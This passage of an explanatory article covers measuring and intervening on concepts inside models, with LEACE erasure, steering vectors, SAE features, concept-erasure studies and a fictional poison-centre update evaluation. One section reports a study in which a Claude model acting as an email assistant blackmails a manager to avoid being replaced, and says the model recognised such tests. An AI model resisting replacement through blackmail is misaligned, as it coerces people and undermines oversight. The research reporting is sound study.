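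| Other dog indoors | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The beagles' average was (0, 1) and the other dogs' was (0, −1). Both edits make the two averages equal, so both erase *beagle*. Setting the second unit to zero also wipes out what it recorded about the setting, at an average squared change of 2. LEACE keeps that information, and its average squared change is only 1. In general, the formula is

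r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − x̄)

where x̄ is the average activation vector. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. No other edit of this kind (a linear map plus a constant) erases the concept with a smaller average squared change. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that removing a direction by steering is a special case of LEACE, for activations that are already centred and rescaled.

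The guarantee covers only linear readers. In the earlier example of four animals at the corners of a square, the striped and plain animals both average (0, 0). By this definition, *striped* is already erased and LEACE would change nothing, even though a curved boundary separates the two groups perfectly. A network's later layers are also nonlinear, so they might recover the concept too.

Even for linear readers, the guarantee is limited. It covers convex losses, the kind used to train ordinary probes, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that other measures can still reveal the concept when the averages are equal. Suppose four beagles have values of 1, 1, 1 and −3 along some direction, and four other dogs all have a value of 0. Both groups average 0, but a cut-off at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight dogs correctly. Averages can also match over all pictures but differ among the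 indoor ones, if the outdoor ones differ the opposite way.

*LEACE* tested whether language models use information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In BERT, an older language model, erasing this information from one layer at a time did little harm before layer 8 and the most in layer 11. Probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers, so the layer where a concept is easiest to read is not always the layer where it matters most.

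In a second experiment, the researchers erased parts of speech from the input to every layer in turn, so that later layers couldn't simply work them out again. These are the models' errors in predicting text, in bits per byte (lower is better):

| Intervention | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Parts of speech removed with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
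| Parts of speech removed with an older method | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |

The models clearly depend on something in those directions. It is harder to establish how much they depend on parts of speech, because the older method erased the same concept and did far more damage. Even the LEACE figure for Pythia 12B is probably too high, because a model that had lost only parts of speech should do at least as well as predicting from token frequencies alone, which gives an error of 2.66. In early runs, LEACE also made some models' activations grow without limit, so the researchers added a correction.

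### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, steered a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. To get a vector for each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters who felt that emotion, averaged its activations on those stories, and subtracted the average across emotions. They stress that the vectors don't imply that the model feels anything.

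In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the vectors whose ordinary activation better predicted the model's preferences also tended to change those preferences more when used for steering, with a correlation of 0.85.

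Another experiment used a fictional office in which the model, working as an email assistant, learns that it will be replaced and that the manager responsible is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model, because the final one recognised the scenario as a test too often. They added or subtracted vectors about 5% as long as a typical activation vector:

| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
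|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The rise to 72% shows that the rest of the model responds to this direction. The fall from 22% to zero is better evidence that the model was already relying on it, but steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" also reduced blackmail, so perhaps many kinds of disturbance make a complicated plan less likely. The increases are harder to explain by disturbance alone. Steering along random directions of equal size could help to settle whether disturbance explains the fall.

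Strong steering can also make a score misleading. As the researchers steered the model further towards "angry", the blackmail rate rose and then fell. At high strength, the model exposed the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret for blackmail. An evaluator who tested only that strength and measured only the blackmail rate might have concluded that anger made the model behave better.

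### Features that look alike but act differently

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for May describes two features, similar to SAE latents, that both respond to the word "green" and have similar top examples. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second had no effect. When they asked for green's hexadecimal code, the six-character form used on web pages, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

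The model used both features, but for different questions. Someone who asked only about grass would have wrongly concluded that the model never used the second. For this model, it may be better to treat *naming green* and *writing the code for green* as two concepts than to treat *green* as one.

The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that activated each feature most, and 0.381 when it also saw the later features that each one connects to. The sample is small and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, but the results suggest that what activates a feature is a poor guide to what the feature does.

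### Good detectors that steer badly

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering for 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero.

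| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to choose SAE latents greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Similarly, across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation between how far apart the positive and negative activations were and how well steering worked.

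Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the poor result for SAEs. They matched latents to the tags that people give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, kept only the best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each latent. Some of these latents steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615 in *AxBench*, but less well than prompting. The comparison favours the new latents because the selection dropped most candidates. Still, it suggests that many earlier failures came from wrong descriptions, so steering with a *beagle* latent may fail because the latent does not represent beagles.

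Wu and colleagues also found that, with every method, models followed instructions less well as the steering got stronger. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage". That description is fair, and the damage is a good reason to use steering for testing models rather than running them.

### What else suffers when a concept is erased

Deliberately erasing a concept can also provide evidence of how finely a model divides concepts. If a model loses *beagle* but still recognises boxers perfectly, it must represent the two at least partly separately.

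Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, erased 11 concepts, including *Harry Potter*, *baseball* and *uranium*, from two language models. Their method, PISCES, uses SAE features to find the parts of the MLP weights that encode a concept, then edits those weights. They tested each concept with 50 open questions and asked similar questions about neighbouring subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for *Harry Potter*. They measured general knowledge with MMLU. Finally, they trained the edited models on text about the concept that left out the answers, and asked the original questions again. All figures are percentages of the original model's score:

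| Model and method | Erased concept | Neighbouring subjects | MMLU | Erased concept after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |

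RMU and ELM are earlier methods that retrain the model. All three methods damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects more than general knowledge, as one would expect if the models group subjects roughly as people do. But part of the gap comes from the tests, because a model can score by guessing on MMLU but can rarely do so on the open questions about neighbouring subjects. People also chose the neighbouring subjects, so the test could not reveal damage to subjects that only the model treats as similar.

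The amount of damage also depends on the method. Erasing the same concepts from Gemma lowered scores on neighbouring subjects by 16% with PISCES and 46% with ELM, so ELM's figure doesn't measure how closely the model links *Harry Potter* to *The Lord of the Rings*. Sparing a neighbour is stronger evidence than damaging it, because a single clean removal shows that the model can keep two concepts apart, whereas shared damage may only mean that the method was imprecise.

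PISCES worked best when the SAE had features as specific as the concept. The SAE had clear features for *golf* but not for *uranium*, and a feature picked for *baseball* might represent sports in general. The better the chosen features matched the concept, the fewer questions about it the model could still answer (a correlation of −0.72 over the 11 concepts).

Much of the knowledge survived erasure. Even with PISCES, the extra training brought the models back to about half to two thirds of their original score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues edited only the MLP layers and note that attention heads, which move information between words, may store knowledge too. According to *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), the strength of PISCES is clearest on open questions, so an edited model may still pick some correct answers from a list when it can no longer produce them without one.

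Erasing a concept from an image generator causes damage that only partly follows human categories. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion, then used a classifier to check pictures of the erased concept, its paraphrases and related concepts that should have survived. Models with *koala* erased could no longer draw a tree kangaroo accurately. This fits a human category, since both animals are marsupials, but it could also be because they look alike, as both are furry and sit in trees. One could separate these explanations by comparing the damage to a marsupial that looks nothing like a koala with the damage to a koala lookalike that isn't a marsupial.

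*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports two results that fit human categories badly. First, edited models still generated laptops after the researchers erased *electronic*. People would expect erasing the category to erase laptops too, but these methods may have removed little more than the link from the word "electronic". Second, when the researchers erased *couch* and then prompted for a large couch with something else, the size sometimes moved to the other object, producing an outsized cat or wine glass. A list of concepts related to couches would not include wine glasses, so an evaluator should also test some unrelated concepts in combination with the erased one.

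### What an intervention can establish

Suppose removing the *beagle* direction lowers accuracy on beagles from 90% to 52%, while removing random directions that disturb other answers just as much lowers it only to 88%. The model then relies on something in the *beagle* direction to recognise these beagles. But the direction, like a probe, may track something that often occurs with the concept, such as countryside if most of the pictures show beagles on hunts.

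If removal has no effect, the evaluator can conclude much less, because the model may have a backup pathway. For example, a model might answer "beagle" whenever either the coat or the ears look right, with a separate direction for each cue. Removing either direction alone might leave accuracy at 90%, while removing both lowers it to 30%. An evaluator who tested one direction at a time would wrongly conclude that the model used neither. After each removal, the evaluator should therefore train a new probe on the same layer and on later ones, remove whatever it finds, and test again. The evaluator can reasonably argue that the model works without the concept only if accuracy stays high once no probe can find it, and even then a non-linear trace may remain.

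Successful steering shows that the later layers can respond to the concept, but not that they do so in normal use. It can still help locate the fault in a model that has stopped answering "beagle". If adding the *beagle* direction when the model processes pictures of beagles brings the answer back, the later part of the model still works, and the fault is probably earlier. Failed steering is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because the direction may be wrong or the strength badly chosen.

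Either kind of intervention can push activations outside their normal range. The evaluator can guard against this by measuring how strongly real pictures activate the direction and staying within the range found. Testing several strengths also helps, because an effect that grows steadily from small changes is more believable than one that appears only at the largest.

To compare two versions of a model, the evaluator has to fit the direction again in each. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same emotion vectors on Claude before and after post-training and found broadly similar patterns of activation, but they assumed that the vectors had kept their meaning. Suppose that removing a newly fitted *beagle* direction lowers accuracy on beagles by 38 points in the old model but only two in the new one, although both recognise about 90% of beagles with the direction in place. The new model has either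 spread the concept over several pathways or begun to recognise beagles by something else, such as the countryside behind them. Testing the new model on beagles photographed indoors should help to show which.

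## Putting the measurements together for a model update

Suppose a poison centre uses a model like CLIP to sort photographs from callers before a specialist looks at them. The developer then fine-tunes the image encoder on medical pictures of rashes, bites and burns, and the centre has to decide whether to switch to the new version. This example and all its numbers are fictional.

Before seeing the new version, the evaluator lists 40 broad concepts, such as *mushroom* and *snake*, and four narrow concepts under each, such as *death cap* and *fly agaric* under *mushroom*, for a total of 200. The evaluator then collects 200 labelled pictures of each of the 160 narrow concepts, or 32,000 in all. For every picture, both versions choose among the 40 broad names, then among the four narrow names in the correct group, so a random guess at the narrow name is right 25% of the time.

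Both versions get 97% of the broad names right. On narrow names, accuracy falls from 88.0% to 87.1%, and few people would hold back an update over that. But accuracy has fallen by an average of 40 points on 11 narrow concepts, while rising by an average of two points on the other 149. Under the rule for choosing a grain, the evaluator can report *snake* as one concept but has to split *mushroom* into narrower ones.

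### Four concepts after the update

The evaluator fills in the same table for each of the 11 damaged concepts and for any others the centre considers critical. These are four of the rows. Figures are in percent, except in the last column, which is in percentage points. Arrows run from the old version to the new one.

| Concept | Answers | Answers, unusual setting | New probe | After remapping | Drop when direction removed |
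|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adder | 92 → 91 | 90 → 88 | 95 → 95 | 91 | 41 → 39 |
| Foxglove | 89 → 47 | 88 → 46 | 93 → 90 | 85 | 38 → 3 |
| Tick | 91 → 92 | 90 → 42 | 94 → 93 | 60 | 44 → 2 |
| Death cap | 88 → 31 | 86 → 30 | 92 → 50 | 33 | 40 → 1 |

The evaluator tests unusual settings with 50 more pictures of each concept in places where it rarely appears. The evaluator trains a new probe on each version's image vectors. To test remapping, the evaluator fits a linear map from the new version's image vectors to the old version's, then compares the mapped vectors with the old version's vectors for the concept names. The evaluator fits the map without any pictures of the concept under test, so the map can't supply the missing information itself. The last column shows how much more accuracy drops when the evaluator removes a newly fitted direction for the concept than when the evaluator removes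 random directions that disturb the model as much. The pictures used to fit this direction show each concept equally often in every setting.

The new version has kept *adder*. It lost seven right answers and gained five, but every measurement is close to its old value.

The updated model misidentifies *foxglove*. A new probe still recognises 90% of the foxglove pictures, and remapping brings the old readout back to 85%, so the information is still there. Removing the foxglove direction now has little effect because the model has stopped using it. The developer can try fitting new name vectors for foxglove and the plants it is confused with, then rerun the whole test to check whether the repair has damaged anything else.

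The new version has replaced *tick* with a shortcut, although its ordinary score went up. The medical pictures nearly always showed ticks on reddened skin, and the model now relies on the skin. The probe doesn't detect this because most of its own pictures show skin too. The removal result alone could mean that the model has spread the concept over several pathways, but then it should still recognise a tick on a sheet of paper. Callers often photograph a tick on a tissue after pulling it out, so the centre can't ignore this failure.

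The new version appears to have lost *death cap*, at least in any form a linear probe can detect. The probe's accuracy is 50%, barely above the 48% it reaches on mushrooms that neither version learned to recognise. Removing the direction has little effect, but this adds no evidence because accuracy was already near guessing. To restore the concept, the developer would have to retrain the model on pictures of mushrooms. Until then, the centre could send every picture that the new version labels "mushroom" to the old version. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a more general method that keeps the old model's predictions and chooses between old and new for each input.

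### What the centre can check without the weights

Anyone who can submit pictures to both versions can fill in the two columns of answers. The probe and the remapping also need the image vectors, which some paid services provide. The centre should save the old version's vectors while it still can, because remapping is impossible without them. Removing a direction inside the encoder requires running the model with altered activations, which in practice requires access to the weights.

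From the answers alone, the centre would discover the problem with ticks. But it couldn't tell that the new version still has the information about foxgloves but not about death caps, because accuracy has fallen sharply on both. That difference matters mainly to the developer, who has to fix the model.

### Correcting for 200 comparisons

The simple correction for false alarms divides the accepted 5% risk by the number of concepts, which gives a limit of 0.025% for each of the 200. A limit this strict misses some real losses.

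The updated model lost 24 right answers on *laburnum*, a poisonous tree, and gained six, so its score fell by nine points. If the update had made no difference, each of these 30 changes would have been as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.14%. This is above the limit of 0.025%, though it would be convincing if laburnum were the only concept tested.

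The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The evaluator ranks the 200 probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.025%. That concept and all those ranked before it count as changed. If laburnum ranks twelfth, its limit is 0.3%, and it counts as changed. The procedure is designed to keep false alarms to about 5%, on average, of the concepts counted as changed. It is better for deciding what to examine further, because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. The stricter limit is better for a public claim that an update damaged a particular concept.

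### Rare concepts and limits set in advance

Suppose the centre receives 30,000 photographs a year, and three show death caps. If each concept counts in proportion to how often it appears, the 57-point fall on death caps lowers the average by about 0.006 points. An evaluator could instead weight mistakes by how much harm they do. The old version would miss 0.4 death caps a year and the new one 2.1. If the new version also made 600 fewer ordinary mistakes, switching would be worthwhile only if a missed death cap were no worse than about 350 ordinary mistakes.

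Nobody can calculate that number precisely, and death caps can kill. It is safer to give critical concepts their own limits, so that gains elsewhere can't offset losses on them. Kanan and colleagues likewise report that some kinds of forgetting may matter more than others, depending on the application.

The centre should write these limits down before anyone tests the new version, or it will be tempted to choose limits that the update already meets. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* describes work that builds a limit into training by constraining the negative flip rate, which measures how often right answers turn wrong, to zero or to a fixed maximum. Zero is too strict for the centre, since even *adder* lost seven answers.

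A workable rule is that, for each critical concept, the evaluator must be 95% confident that accuracy has fallen by less than five points. Suppose that, on 200 pictures testing a concept, the updated model gets ten wrong that the old model got right, and four right that the old model got wrong. The measured fall is three points and isn't statistically significant, but the true fall could plausibly be as large as 6.1 points, so the concept fails. With 500 pictures and the same proportions, that upper limit would be 4.9 points, and the concept would pass. The developer therefore can't get an update approved by testing the model on too few pictures.

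This rule needs no correction for the number of concepts, because every critical concept has to pass. If one of them has really fallen by five points or more, the update has at most about a 5% chance of passing. Sound updates will sometimes fail by chance, but testing more pictures makes this less likely.

### Changes that the update should make

Some of the old answers ought to change. Suppose the centre also files plants as poisonous, irritating or harmless, and new guidelines move poinsettias from poisonous to irritating. The old version classified 190 of 200 poinsettias as poisonous. The new one classifies 170 as irritating, 24 as poisonous and six as harmless. Its accuracy is 85% under the new guidelines, but scoring both versions under the old ones would show a fall from 95% to 12%.

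Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*, study updates in which the pictures stay the same but the correct labels change. A category might split in two, merge with another or get a new boundary. They prove that no method can detect such a change from unlabelled pictures alone, because the pictures look the same under the old and new definitions. The evaluator therefore needs a written list of the intended changes.

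They divide the test pictures into those whose correct label has changed and those whose label hasn't. Rewrite accuracy is the share of the changed group that the new model gets right under the new definitions, and preservation accuracy is the share of the unchanged group that it gets right. A further measure, obsolete retention, records how far the model still gives outdated answers. For the poinsettias, rewrite accuracy is 85% and 12% of the answers are obsolete. These are some of the paper's results with four labelled examples of each changed concept, in percent:

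| Method | Rewrite accuracy | Preservation accuracy | Obsolete retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 51.6 | 94.2 | 41.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.7 | 80.1 | 13.6 |
| EWC | 73.8 | 92.4 | 27.1 |
| Replaying old examples | 78.4 | 91.0 | 21.9 |
| SemReWrite | 88.9 | 93.4 | 7.9 |

EWC and replay, which are meant to prevent forgetting, also preserved many answers that had become wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning replaced more of these but damaged answers that were still right. This damage grew with more data, and preservation accuracy fell from 84.8% to 74.2% as the number of labelled examples per changed concept rose from one to 16. SemReWrite, the researchers' own method, estimates how likely each picture is to be affected and changes the model's representation of it accordingly.

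The 51.6% for the model without an update is puzzling. If the correct label really did change for every picture in the changed group, a model that still follows the old definitions should get almost none of them right. The comparison between methods is therefore more useful than the absolute figures.

A bias inherited from the old model should disappear too. Kanan and colleagues give bias mitigation as one reason for updating foundation models. Suppose the centre's model also labels hospital staff in photographs, and the old version labelled most women as nurses. It got 96 of 100 women nurses right, but only 58 of 100 women doctors. The new version gets 90 of the nurses and 88 of the doctors right. Under a five-point limit, the update would fail because of the six-point drop on women nurses, although the old version probably got some of those six answers right only because of the bias.

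The evaluator should list this bias as an intended change and check whether it is gone, for example by measuring the share of women doctors the model calls nurses. It also makes sense to set the limit on the average for the two jobs, which has risen from 77% to 89%. EWC and replay kept obsolete labels, so they may well keep biases too.

At the seminar that Kanan and colleagues describe, Martin Mundt argued that adding knowledge without forgetting any is not always realistic. One of Mundt's examples was a collection of books spanning 250 years, during which changes in language and society had made some knowledge outdated.

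### What developers and benchmarks report

Developers report regressions, but mostly for broad categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) compared updated ChatGPT models with their predecessors. In simulated conversations about self-harm, which OpenAI had designed to be difficult, the share of replies that followed its policies fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of violations tripled. OpenAI reported the fall as statistically significant, but said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in online tests and would keep monitoring.

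In a different test, the score for handling extremism fell from 0.943 to 0.906, and OpenAI called the two models comparable because the difference wasn't statistically significant. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also described a regression on hateful images as not significant. A poison centre couldn't accept that reasoning for death caps, because a small test can easily miss a real loss. OpenAI comes closer to retesting individual abilities with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It checks that the new model resists the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing.

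Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour compared with Claude Opus 5. It also shows how an average can hide changes. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, but its net score hardly changed.

Outside testers find losses as well. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 points higher than its predecessor on a test of long office projects but presented its work less well. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge how relevant a text is to a search. After an upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the regression rate was 4.8% with one prompting method and 11.5% with another. An organisation should therefore test an update with the prompts it uses.

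Benchmarks for continual learning usually report accuracy on earlier tasks. In *Plug-and-Play Compositionality for Boosting Continual Learning with Foundation Models*, Liao, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard benchmarks weren't designed to test whether a model can combine concepts. They know of only one framework that studies this systematically. It trains a model on a series of tasks, then tests it on new combinations of the same concepts. For the poison centre, a comparable test might use death caps in a frying pan.

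Kanan and colleagues report that the seminar's participants want tests that use fewer resources but still cover a broad range of abilities, and benchmarks based on real applications. They also suggest looking for changes in a model's weights or representations first, then testing only the knowledge that seems vulnerable. The poison centre's evaluator works in the opposite order, from answers to representations. The suggested order would require many fewer test questions, but nobody has yet shown that changes in representations predict which concepts will fail.

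### The case for task-level tests

A sceptic could say that the centre should test the new version on 2,000 recent photographs from callers and switch if the score goes up. That would cost far less than collecting 40,000 labelled pictures. It would also test the model on the centre's real work, with each kind of case as common as it is in practice. Nobody would have to decide what a concept is or whether a linear probe has found one.

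The argument about cost has some support among specialists. Kanan, in *Continual Learning Beyond Forgetting*, argues that researchers have focused too much on forgetting and should aim for the most retention and useful transfer per unit of computation. Money spent probing *foxglove* might do more good if it paid for further training.

Task-level tests should come first, and they may be enough for a fixed job with frequent, similar cases. But 2,000 photographs would be unlikely to include even one death cap. The ticks would probably be on skin, so the score wouldn't fall until more callers began sending pictures of ticks on tissues. Task-level tests also don't avoid disputed units, because whoever chooses the photographs and labels decides which distinctions count, usually without writing the decision down.

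Once the pictures exist, much of the concept-level evaluation also takes little extra work. Sorting the answers by concept takes almost no extra computation, and the evaluator needs the probe, the remapping and the interventions only for concepts that have failed or are critical. If the centre can't test 160 narrow concepts, it could add a few hundred pictures of each of its most dangerous plants, animals and mushrooms to the 2,000 photographs. That would be enough to detect the loss of *death cap*, and some pictures of ticks on tissues would reveal the shortcut.
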